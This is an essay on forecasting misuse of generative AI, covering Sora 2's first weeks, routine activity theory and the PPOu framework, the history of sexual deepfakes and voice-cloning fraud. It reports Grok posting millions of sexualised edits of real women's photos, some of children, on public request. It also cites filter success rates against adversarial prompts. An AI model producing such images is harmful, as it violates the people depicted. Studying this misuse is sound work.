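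OpenAI had also tested its filters on thousands of prompts designed to get round them. The filters stopped 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness, 96.0% of other sexual content, 95.1% of violence and gore, and 96.8% of extremist or hateful content. OpenAI published no such figures for fraud, copyright or impersonation. A user who kept trying could still get past a filter that stops 98.4% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of getting through, it would take about 60 attempts on average. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI could penalise repeat offenders.

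These facts support the ranking below. It was made in hindsight, so its order and deadlines look easier to get right than they were.

| Rank | Misuse | Why it might start early | What stands in the way | Deadline for a first documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Videos of copyrighted characters without permission | Fans already want them, and a refused request costs nothing | OpenAI acts on complaints from owners | 2 days |
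| 2 | Degrading or misleading videos of dead public figures | Everybody knows their faces and voices, and they cannot complain | Perhaps the ban on public figures | 1 week |
| 3 | Degrading videos of users who shared their likeness | Any stranger can use the face of someone who chose the open setting | The user can see and delete each video | 1 week |
| 4 | Invented news footage passed off as real | Other platforms provide a large audience | The watermark | 2 weeks |
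| 5 | Sexual videos of people who gave no consent | Demand is strong | The likeness rule, the filters and easier tools elsewhere | More than a month |
| 6 | Fraud by impersonating a living person | The rewards are large | The likeness rule, the watermark and the need to collect money | More than a month |

Hindsight matters most in the second row. The consent rule protects living people because they can record a cameo or refuse to. Dead people can't do either, so OpenAI had to block all of them or leave all of them unprotected. In the system card, OpenAI promised to block real people and public figures but did not mention the dead, so anyone who relied on the card alone might reasonably have expected the app to refuse to depict them. A single request on launch day would have shown whether it did. A forecaster writing in September 2025 might also have put election hoaxes or fraud at the top,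 since many experts had been warning about them.

### What users did in the first weeks

The copyright cases appeared immediately. *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, from the technology news site 404 Media, described the app's first days as a free-for-all, with clips such as SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform. *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025), a Washington Post report on the first 24 hours carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, also found realistic police camera footage and imitations of television shows. OpenAI's head of media partnerships told the Post that the company would block copyrighted characters when their owners asked.

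Degrading videos of users who had shared their likeness also appeared on the first day. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, opened her cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. An account called "JustineLover" then posted a series of clips of her being splattered with sticky white liquid. Ezarik said that somebody had removed the account before its videos reached her feed. The cameo feature let her act as her own guardian, and she said she checks how people use her likeness so that she can delete anything unacceptable.

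Dead public figures had no such protection. The Washington Post produced fake footage of John F. Kennedy in its own tests. By 5 October it was clear that the ban on public figures did not cover dead celebrities, according to Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*, which quoted PC Magazine. Android Authority's *From Stephen Hawking to Michael Jackson* (2025) reported on 8 October that the number of such videos was growing. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes some of the worst, which showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things. On 7 October his daughter, Bernice King, asked people to stop.

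At first, OpenAI let representatives of the "recently deceased" ask it to block their likenesses in Sora. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* noted that the company had not defined the term, though Robin Williams died in 2014 and Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of King. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the estates of other historical figures could request the same, but that it was unclear who would qualify or whether each family would have to apply separately.

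The guardian lag for King was 16 days. For other dead people it lasted until someone with legal authority noticed the videos and complained. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, argues that this shifted the work of finding misuse onto individuals and estates. The lag was shorter for copyright, and users were complaining about constant refusals eight days after the launch. Living people who had not recorded a cameo had imperfect protection from the first day. The difference between copyright owners and families supports Farrell's point about who bears the loss, because copyright owners can sue for large sums, while a grieving family usually has to rely on embarrassing the company publicly.

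Some early videos were hoaxes about living people. Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer who had let the public use his likeness, appeared in fake clips of a hit-and-run and a disturbance on an aeroplane. On 13 October, a British outlet reported widespread confusion over fake videos in which Paul seemed to come out as gay. His consent probably made the clips easier to produce, and it did not stop people from believing them.

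The later rows are harder to check. Fortune (2025) reported in November that nonconsensual images had proliferated on the app, but that term includes images that aren't sexual. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects news stories about AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (2025) covers the second week of October. Most of the stories are about dead celebrities, copyright or hoaxes, and fraud appears mainly as a risk.

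News coverage is a poor way to score a forecast because it favours famous victims. Newspapers are unlikely to report on a teenager humiliated in a clip that classmates share, and a company that loses money may prefer to keep quiet. The OECD's labels are also unreliable, since software assigns them. The software classified one newspaper's story headlined "Hollywood-AI battle heats up" as an incident and another newspaper's story with the same headline as background information, so a count of incidents would depend on which newspaper was used.

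### Fixing the indicators in advance

The Sora case also shows how easily the theory can become circular, explaining whichever misuse came first without predicting it. Once the King videos had spread, it was natural to say that dead people were suitable targets because nobody was guarding them. If fraud had come first, it would have been just as natural to say that living people were suitable targets because they have money.

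Steinmetz (2025) makes a more general form of this objection in *Routine Activities Theory*, a critique of the theory. Some criteria for a suitable target or capable guardian just describe what a target or guardian is, so they may be tautological. Others depend on what the offender perceives, making the theory hard to tell apart from rational choice theory or deterrence theory, which explain crime by the rewards and punishments offenders expect. Steinmetz also finds the theory vague about which social changes matter and how they alter people's routines.

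The point about perception applies directly to the expected gain formula, which is a rational choice calculation. This is much less of a problem for a forecaster, who can borrow from both theories, than for someone who wants to know which one is correct. Circularity is more serious because it would make the forecast worthless.

The remedy is to choose the indicators and how to measure them before any misuse appears. On the first day of an app like Sora, a forecaster could request ten clips of living celebrities, ten of dead ones and ten of cartoon characters, and count the refusals for each group. Demand could be measured by the number of fake videos of each kind on a large platform in the previous month. The forecaster should also name the guardians in advance. Otherwise, when an expected misuse fails to appear, the forecaster can always find some overlooked guardian to credit.

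The questions need to be narrow enough that two people would answer them the same way. Project MARC's raters disagreed partly because they read the questions differently. Counting refusals leaves less room for interpretation. If the scores and weights are fixed and published, anyone can test whether higher-scoring offences appear earlier by comparing the ranking with the dates they appeared.

Settling on a set of indicators does not show that they are the right ones. Steinmetz still regards routine activity theory as extremely useful for describing crime, and recommends treating it as an "approach", as Cohen and Felson originally did, rather than as a complete explanation. That seems right for forecasting too. Forecasters can use the theory to choose what to measure, but they have to estimate the weight of each factor from the records of earlier releases.

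### The PPOu framework

Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Sastry, who worked at OpenAI, start from the AI system rather than from offenders and victims. Their PPOu framework is named for its three stages, plausibility, performance and observed use. For a system X and a malicious use Y, an analyst checks whether X can do Y at all, how well it does Y, and whether people use it for Y.

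At the plausibility stage, testers called red-teamers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. They can do this before release, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the system lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an added tool may bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

The performance stage measures how useful the system would be to a real offender. In one experiment, researchers sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones only a few per cent less often. A system also has to be better than what offenders already have. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, but the exercise did not test whether a search engine would have helped as much. Another study in this stage modelled the cost of using a language model for propaganda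 and examined how the savings depend on the share of usable text and the risk of discovery, which correspond roughly to p and q in the expected gain formula.

Observed use covers what people do, who does it and how often, and it can differ widely from predictions. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including the sharing of child sexual abuse material.

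The framework is much better than routine activity theory at establishing what a model can do, for which criminologists have no method. It is weaker on victims and guardians because Goldstein and Sastry chose to leave prevention outside its scope, although they acknowledge that defences affect how likely a misuse is. The framework also assesses one misuse at a time, so it does not predict which will come first or when. In Sora's case, a plausibility test would have shown within minutes that the app made videos of dead people, but not that families would object within a week or that OpenAI would take 16 days to act on videos of King.

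The two methods work well together. The plausibility and performance stages can supply estimates of p and c before a release, and the theory adds targets and guardians. Observed use then provides evidence to score the forecast. Goldstein and Sastry warn that even good forecasting practice would leave considerable uncertainty. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most papers had a success rate below 50%.

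Neither method can deal with a misuse that nobody has listed. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that uses a radio and imitated voices to break into air traffic control channels, causing accidents. Nobody will test whether pilots would be fooled unless someone first asks whether such an attack is possible.

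## Why did deepfakes begin with sexual images of women?

In the Sora ranking, sexual videos of people who had not consented came fifth, partly because OpenAI's rules and filters restricted them. Eight years earlier, the first deepfakes were mainly videos of this kind. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which AI makes a real person seem to do or say something they never did. The word comes from a forum where people used the technique to make pornography. Researchers use the term "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery" for AI-generated sexual images of a real person that are made or shared without that person's consent.

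### From a Reddit forum to DeepNude

People made fake sexual pictures long before AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) traces them from photographs combined in the darkroom to images edited in Photoshop. By 2017, Reddit had a forum called r/CelebFakes where, according to The Daily Dot, users put celebrities' faces on the bodies of adult models.

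According to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the security company Deeptrace, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. The user, a programmer working from home with no special expertise in machine learning, had put the face of the actress Gal Gadot into a pornographic video. The software needed hundreds of pictures of a face, which are easy to find for a film star.

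Other users had made the technique easier by the middle of January 2018 with a simple program called FakeApp, according to an essay in VICE. On 26 January, Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) reported that people were already making videos of women they knew, using photographs from the women's social media accounts.

Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, 97 days after it opened, and rewrote its rules on involuntary pornography, as VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported. The forum had more than 91,000 subscribers by then. According to The Week's *Deepfakes*, similar bans by Twitter, Pornhub and the video site Gfycat the previous week had put pressure on Reddit. But the face-swapping code was already public, and the first websites devoted to deepfake pornography appeared the same month. In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer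 described people on discussion boards asking for fakes of coworkers, classmates and friends, at a going rate of about $20.

DeepNude, an app launched on 23 June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds and required no skill. Its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it did not work on men. The free version put a large watermark on each picture, and a $50 licence removed most of it. Four days after the launch, the news site Motherboard published a critical article, and so many people tried to download the app that the app's website went down within a day. The developers then withdrew it because, they said, "the world is not ready for DeepNude". They had counted 95,464 active users that month.

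The withdrawal achieved little because others repackaged the software and shared it. Two new websites offered what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 a month. The developers sold the business in July for $30,000. Clarke suspected that press stories had taught people to cheat the London Underground's ticket machines, and the coverage of DeepNude seems to have had a similar effect.

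### What Deeptrace counted in 2019

In June and July 2019, Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December. Deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites another 802, together 96% of the total. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had drawn more than 134 million views. Every person Ajder and colleagues identified on the pornography sites was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. On 14 YouTube channels of non-pornographic deepfakes, 61% of the people shown were men.

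The 96% is the best-known figure about deepfakes, but it covers only the videos Deeptrace could find. Deeptrace searched English-language sources for the word "deepfake" and for sites and channels devoted to such videos. Pornography sites advertise their fakes, but hoaxes and frauds work only if nobody labels them as fake, so this search was bound to miss deceptive videos. The count also left out still images, including everything DeepNude produced. Two of the pornography sites may have included some videos made without AI.

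Even so, the main finding is probably right. For pornography to fall below half of the total, Deeptrace would have had to miss more than 13,400 other videos, even if it missed no pornographic ones. The finding about who appeared in the videos is weaker. The researchers looked up names from the sites in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people, so private individuals were very unlikely to appear in the results.

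### Paid requests on MrDeepfakes

After Reddit's ban, many of the forum's users moved to MrDeepfakes, a site founded in 2018 that combined a video library with a forum for requests. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on the site's public pages from October and November 2023. The site then held about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion total views. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women, and most were actors or musicians. Only 43 were political figures.

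Users of the forum posted 830 requests offering payment and 411 asking for free videos. Only 58 posts named a price, which averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. More than 90% of buyers posted only one request, perhaps because they dealt privately with a seller afterwards. There were few sellers by comparison, and one replied to 531 requests.

The site's rules allowed videos only of celebrities, with at least 100,000 followers on most social networks. But 14% of the people Han and colleagues looked up fell far below that minimum, including 38 Guatemalan newsreaders who appeared in more than 300 videos, all by the same two users. Two buyers asked for videos of women they knew. One of them said the video was of his partner, and that a seller had delivered it within a week from just a few photographs.

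### Undressing services and private targets

MrDeepfakes served buyers who wanted realistic videos, while other businesses sold something quicker and cheaper. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 websites that undress people in photographs. A customer uploads a picture and clicks a button, and some services charge as little as six cents an image. Most of the sites pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers, according to an article about the research published by USENIX, a computing association. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post on the social media platform X asking readers whether they wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

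Other people make the images at home with models that anyone can download. *Deepfakes on Demand (2025)* counted 810 customised versions of one such model, Stable Diffusion, that were labelled as deepfakes on public hosting sites. Customising a model to produce one person's likeness took about 20 photographs.

The most recent large count comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum that, unlike MrDeepfakes, does not limit requests to celebrities. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from its Adult Requests board (27 January to 8 March 2026). They identified 24,105 sexual fakes, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities, and compare that share with 4.7% in earlier studies.

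That comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier studies covered places that banned or discouraged private targets. The majority is also narrow, and the software that sorted celebrities from other people was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could be on either side of half. The requests are clearer evidence, because those for private people outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one.

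### Grok's image-editing feature

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted a sexual fake had to find a tool, supply a photograph, generate the picture and post it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, merged these steps into one. xAI also owns X, where anyone can address Grok's account. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to change her clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture in public.

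xAI had already added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. The Independent dates the feature for altering real photographs to 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests exploded. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both methods.

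| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days, from 29 December | 9 days, from 31 December |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| Method | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to the total | One AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, with a selection checked by hand |
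| People covered | Men, women and children | Women |
| Sexualised share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated number | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

Sampling error explains almost none of the difference, since a random sample of 20,000 gives the 65% a margin of error of about one percentage point. The Center covered more people and two more days, and it counted any image of someone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Times aimed for a conservative figure. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 in total. That estimate is less precise, since sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

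Neither figure is a count of abuse. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. Some users were altering pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and some women may already have been wearing swimwear in the originals. But if one in ten of the images in the Times estimate was non-consensual, Grok would have produced 180,000 such images in nine days, more than four times the number of videos on MrDeepfakes at its peak. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and restricted it further the following week.

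### Motive without profit

Motivated offenders existed before the technology. Members of r/CelebFakes were already making sexual fakes by hand for pleasure, and the first deepfakes were a better way to do the same thing. A forecaster in 2017 could have answered the question about existing demand by looking at Reddit.

Money was not necessary, since the requests on 4chan are part of a non-commercial exchange and a third of those on MrDeepfakes offered no payment. Paid requests on MrDeepfakes did get a first reply sooner, after a median of 16 hours compared with five days for free ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe financial gain as apparently one of the main motives for perpetrators, but this probably fits the people who run undressing sites better than the people who use them.

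Han and colleagues read 263 of the paid requests to find out what buyers wanted. Nearly a quarter explicitly mentioned the buyer's own sexual pleasure. In 7%, buyers presented the video as a service to other members, and some called the makers artists. Other buyers wanted power over the woman, including one who hoped a video would "humble her".

A sexual fake also doesn't have to deceive anyone. Viewers of deepfake pornography often know it is fake and do not care, whereas a fraud fails if the victim notices. In the expected gain formula, the chance of success was high even when the faces flickered and the lighting was wrong, and the chance of a penalty for an anonymous user was close to zero. The best explanation of why sexual videos came before other misuses is probably that the early tools were good enough to make them but not yet good enough for most kinds of deception.

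Disapproval did not prevent sexual deepfakes either. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States about deepfakes of themselves. Most respondents strongly opposed anyone making them and opposed sharing them even more, but some found seeking them out more acceptable. A maker can therefore expect some viewers who would not make such images themselves.

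The previous section's waiting-time formula applies better to the first case of misuse than to misuse at scale, because a few people produce much of the material. One 4chan user posted 780 fakes. In Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok conversations, collected in February and March 2026, 839 users obtained 1,526 sexual fakes, and the 170 users who obtained more than one accounted for 56% of the fakes.

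### Photographs as targets

An offender needs photographs of the target, and the number needed has generally fallen.

| Method | Photographs needed | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping software, late 2017 | Hundreds | Technical skill and a powerful computer |
| Online face-swapping service, 2019 | 250 at one service | Two days' wait, with prices at such services starting at $2.99 a video |
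| DeepNude, 2019 | 1 | 30 seconds, free or $50 |
| Customised image model, 2025 | About 20 | Some setting up, with guides available |
| Undressing website, 2024 | 1 | From six cents an image |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | 1, often already on X | One public reply |

The choice of targets fits Cohen and Felson's account of what makes a target suitable. Celebrities were the most visible and accessible targets while the software needed hundreds of pictures. Once one picture was enough, almost anyone with a social media profile was accessible too.

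The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparisons within 4chan, where the same rules apply to every target. Private people appeared in 60% of the videos, which a user can make from a single photograph, and in 53% of the images. The image model that people most often customise to reproduce one person's face accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of private people. Offenders seem to choose the method that suits the photographs they have.

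The chronology fits the theory less well, because private women were already targets in January 2018. Many people had posted enough photographs on social media for the early software to use, so one person with a grudge or a crush was enough to produce the first case. The theory better explains why private targets later became common. Researchers may also have noticed these targets late, because they studied MrDeepfakes and public model libraries, where celebrity material collects. Cui and colleagues point out that fakes of private people rarely leave the thread where they were posted, and that the victims may never find out.

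### Guardians who were absent or supplied the tool

The woman in the photograph isn't present at the offence, so she cannot act as a guardian. Reddit nevertheless told its users that it would rely on reports from the people depicted, so those people had to find the images themselves. Deleting freely downloadable models from hosting sites does little to make them unavailable. Cui and colleagues followed links to 1,451 sexual models shared on 4chan and found that nearly all were available from a single archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had been deleted at least once from the site that first hosted them.

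The managers of MrDeepfakes actively helped the offenders. They checked that sellers could produce good fakes, gave them a "trusted" badge and let them skip moderation. Some moderators sold videos themselves. Eck's account of how controllers fail does not cover managers who organise the trade.

X had more control than any of them. xAI ran both the tool and the site where the images were posted, so it could have refused the requests, blocked the posts or removed the feature on the first day. Musk's own picture instead advertised the feature, and on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Farrell's question about who bears the loss applies here too, because the women in the pictures bore it while the platform gained traffic.

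The simple formula from the first section does not cover this case, because it assumes a guardian can only reduce crime or, when G is zero, make no difference. A manager who supplies the tool increases both the number of people able to offend and the number of targets within their reach. A forecaster should therefore ask what a manager stands to gain from a misuse, as well as whether the manager can stop it.

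### Victims and perpetrators in surveys

Counts of images do not show how many people are victims, since one actress may appear in hundreds of videos. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 10 countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of those surveyed, 2.2% said somebody had made or shared such images of them, and 1.8% admitted some form of perpetration. That is only about 350 and 290 people across 10 countries, so differences between countries are unreliable.

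Men were more likely than women to admit being perpetrators, but also more likely to report being victims, according to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization (2025)*, a survey covering a wider range of abuse with both real and fake images, found that men and women were victims at equal rates. Almost a quarter of respondents had experienced at least one form of abuse, such as someone taking or sharing intimate images of them without consent or threatening to share them. The paper suggests that sextortion, in which criminals obtain sexual pictures and demand money to keep them private, may have raised the figure for men.

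These results conflict with the image counts less than they seem to. Sextortion is a different offence, and its victims know about it because the criminal has to contact them. A woman whose colleague has put her photograph through an undressing site may not know the picture exists, so she can't report it in a survey. The surveys also count people, while the studies of websites count images. Both surveys predate Grok's feature.

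Evidence about teenagers is thinner. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (2025)* cites a survey by the child protection organisation Thorn, in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This does not mean that one in ten has made such images, because a whole school can know about a single incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes pupils using undressing apps to make and share pictures of classmates, most of them girls. These offenders are not specialists, and this is one of the few AI misuses in which offender and victim see each other daily.

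### Why the victims are women

Almost every count of the images shows mostly women. Women were 95% of the people Han and colleagues identified on MrDeepfakes. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined Civitai, a site for sharing image models where users offer rewards for pictures or models they want. It found 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, and users had labelled most of these requests as non-sexual. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found that 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the first days of the Grok surge showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people presented as women. The later sample by Fontana and colleagues gives almost the same share.

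Routine activity theory does not explain why deepfakes began with sexual images of women, because it takes offenders' inclinations as given, and here those inclinations determine who the victims are. Photographs of men are just as public, just as easy to copy and no better guarded. The YouTube deepfakes in Deeptrace's count featured mostly men, so the software evidently worked on their faces. Of Cohen and Felson's four properties, only value can account for the difference, and saying that offenders value sexual images of women more merely restates the finding.

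A large part of the imbalance probably exists because most people who make and watch this material are men attracted to women. Sexual pleasure was the motive that buyers on MrDeepfakes stated most often. But pornography with consenting performers is abundant and free, so desire alone doesn't explain why someone wants a picture of a particular woman who has not agreed to it. Nor does it explain images meant to degrade. Indicator, a news site, reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor.

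Feminist scholars start from this lack of consent. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley use the term "image-based sexual abuse" for making or sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Many writers prefer it to "revenge porn", which implies that the victim did something to provoke revenge. On this view, the fakes belong with other kinds of sexual violence and harassment, and they can punish a woman because people judge women more harshly than men for sexual exposure. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Deeptrace that deepfake pornography is a weapon against women that can make it hard to stay online, keep a job or feel safe. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people about image-based abuse and found that it caused isolation and a lasting break in victims' social lives, as well as immediate distress.

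This account explains cases that the theory and simple desire do not, such as the buyer who hoped a video would humble the woman in it. It also explains why the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. As a claim about offenders, it is harder to test, because Han and colleagues describe their evidence on power as anecdotal, most requests give no motive, and someone who wants sexual pleasure may also enjoy control. The surveys that find similar rates among men show that image-based abuse as a whole is not confined to women, although most sexual deepfakes show women.

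A forecaster can predict that offenders will target women without knowing why they do. It would have been enough to check who was already in the pictures on r/CelebFakes, or who suffers most from sexual harassment by older means. The forecasting checklist's question about existing demand should therefore cover whom offenders already target as well as how many offenders there are. With DeepNude, forecasters could have identified the targets on the day of release, because the app worked only on photographs of women.

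## Was fraud the first misuse of voice cloning?

Sexual deepfakes spread early partly because viewers did not have to believe they were real. A voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, seems better suited to fraud, since someone answering the phone has little besides the voice to identify the caller. The best-known early case was a fraud against a British energy company in March 2019. But when a start-up called ElevenLabs opened realistic voice cloning to the public in January 2023, the first misuse reporters found was internet trolls making celebrities' voices say slurs.

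### The British energy company

Nearly everything known about the 2019 case comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The head of the British company got a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money. Later that day they called a third time, again posing as the boss, and asked for a second payment. He refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The first payment had gone to a Hungarian bank account, and the fraudsters moved it on to Mexico and other places.

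Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, made the claim that AI produced the voice. The victim told the insurer that he had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch had also copied his own voice with commercial software and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that such a fraud was possible in 2019, but not that the fraudsters used the software. A good mimic could also have imitated the accent, and the victim, who had sent €220,000 to a stranger, had some reason to prefer an explanation that made the deception seem more sophisticated. The police investigation ended, and Kirsch said investigators had not identified any suspects.

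AI was therefore a plausible explanation, and perhaps the most likely one, but nobody proved it. *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic Voice of a UK-Based Firm's CEO's Boss*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, keeps the word "allegedly". Other accounts omit the doubt. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on verifying what people see and hear, lists the case as a documented incident and places the company in the United Arab Emirates instead of the UK.

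This may not have been the earliest case. Several officials told The Wall Street Journal they had not heard of another crime that clearly used AI, but an official at Europol, the European police agency, said earlier ones might have gone unreported or unrecognised. This one became known because the company made an insurance claim and the insurer talked to a newspaper.

### Two larger frauds in Hong Kong

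According to Nautilus' *Is that really your boss on the phone*, a bank manager in Hong Kong received a request in 2020 to transfer $35 million for a merger. He thought it came from the director of a client company and began making the payments, but the merger did not exist. The case became public the following year through a court document in which investigators from the United Arab Emirates asked American authorities to help trace some of the money. The investigators said the fraudsters had cloned the director's voice, but the public accounts do not explain how they knew.

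The evidence is stronger for the third fraud. Early in 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker in Hong Kong had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. His employer, the British engineering company Arup, later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The worker saw and heard fake versions of his colleagues, so the case is as much an example of video deepfakes as of voice cloning.

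Investigators can be much surer when they find the person who made the recording. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that a political consultant named Steven Kramer was behind the call, and that a magician made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. The public records of the three company frauds are less complete.

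All three frauds targeted an employee with the authority to move a large sum at someone else's request. Fraudsters were already impersonating executives by email, so cloning improved an existing crime. The ceiling in the expected gain formula explains why anyone would bother to clone a voice. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a convincing clone cost $1,000 in software, time and collected recordings in 2019. A fraud with a 1% chance of yielding $243,000 has an expected take of $2,430, so it is worth attempting if the risk of punishment is small. A prank that its maker values at $10 is not worth attempting even if it is sure to work.

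### ElevenLabs' first week

ElevenLabs opened a test version of its service to the public on 23 January 2023. People could sign up quickly, and the company said it could clone a voice from a clean recording of a little over a minute, according to Vice. Four years earlier, a fraudster would probably have needed many hours of real recordings to stitch together a fake from them.

On Sunday 29 January, six days after the launch, 4chan users posted fake audio clips of celebrities speaking. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) also mentions clips of the film directors Quentin Tarantino and George Lucas. The next day, ElevenLabs said it had found "an increasing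 number of voice cloning misuse cases" but did not describe them.

The link to ElevenLabs is inferred, but the evidence is good. One post with many of the clips included a link to the company's test version, and some users said ElevenLabs had banned them. The posters had no reason to hide their methods, since nobody on the forum needed to believe the recordings were real.

This is also why the trolls were easy to find. A successful fraudster hides the clone, and the victim may never learn of it. If someone used ElevenLabs to deceive a pensioner on 25 January, the case might never have been recorded, or might have been recorded months later as an ordinary telephone scam. The clips are therefore the first reported misuse of the service, but less visible misuse may have come before them. Still, fraud is very unlikely to have been nearly as common in that first week. The forum was full of clips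 within days, whereas a fraudster had to choose a victim, find a recording of someone the victim trusted, write a script and arrange to collect the money.

Cheaper cloning explains the change in order. Barrington and colleagues put the price of instant cloning at as little as $5 a month, and in January 2023 making a clone mostly took a few minutes of someone's time. A prank worth only $10 to its maker was now worthwhile, and far more people could make one. Company fraud had been worth attempting before the launch, so it became only slightly more attractive.

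ElevenLabs was the manager in this case, and it could trace every recording to the user who had made it. That helps to identify an offender afterwards, but it does not stop the first offence, particularly if people can open an account without proving who they are. The company then considered requiring payment details, identity checks or manual approval of each clone, none of which had been in place during the week when the trolls used the service. Each of these would increase the effort or risk involved in misuse.

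### Relatives in trouble

In a third kind of misuse, someone phones a parent or grandparent, pretends to be a relative who has been arrested, hurt or kidnapped, and asks for money immediately. Americans call this a grandparent scam or family emergency scheme, and it is older than voice cloning. Without cloning, fraudsters could disguise their voices with crying and a bad line, and rely on a frightened victim to supply the relative's name.

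In March 2023, about two months after the ElevenLabs launch, the US Federal Trade Commission warned that scammers were using AI to enhance these schemes, as NBC Washington reported. The agency said a caller needed only a short clip of a relative's voice and a cloning program. The following month an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, described a call in which she heard her daughter sobbing "Mom, I messed up" before a man took over the phone. Popular Science's *A mom thought her daughter had been kidnapped* presents the voice as a clone, and the evidence is that DeStefano recognised it as her daughter's.

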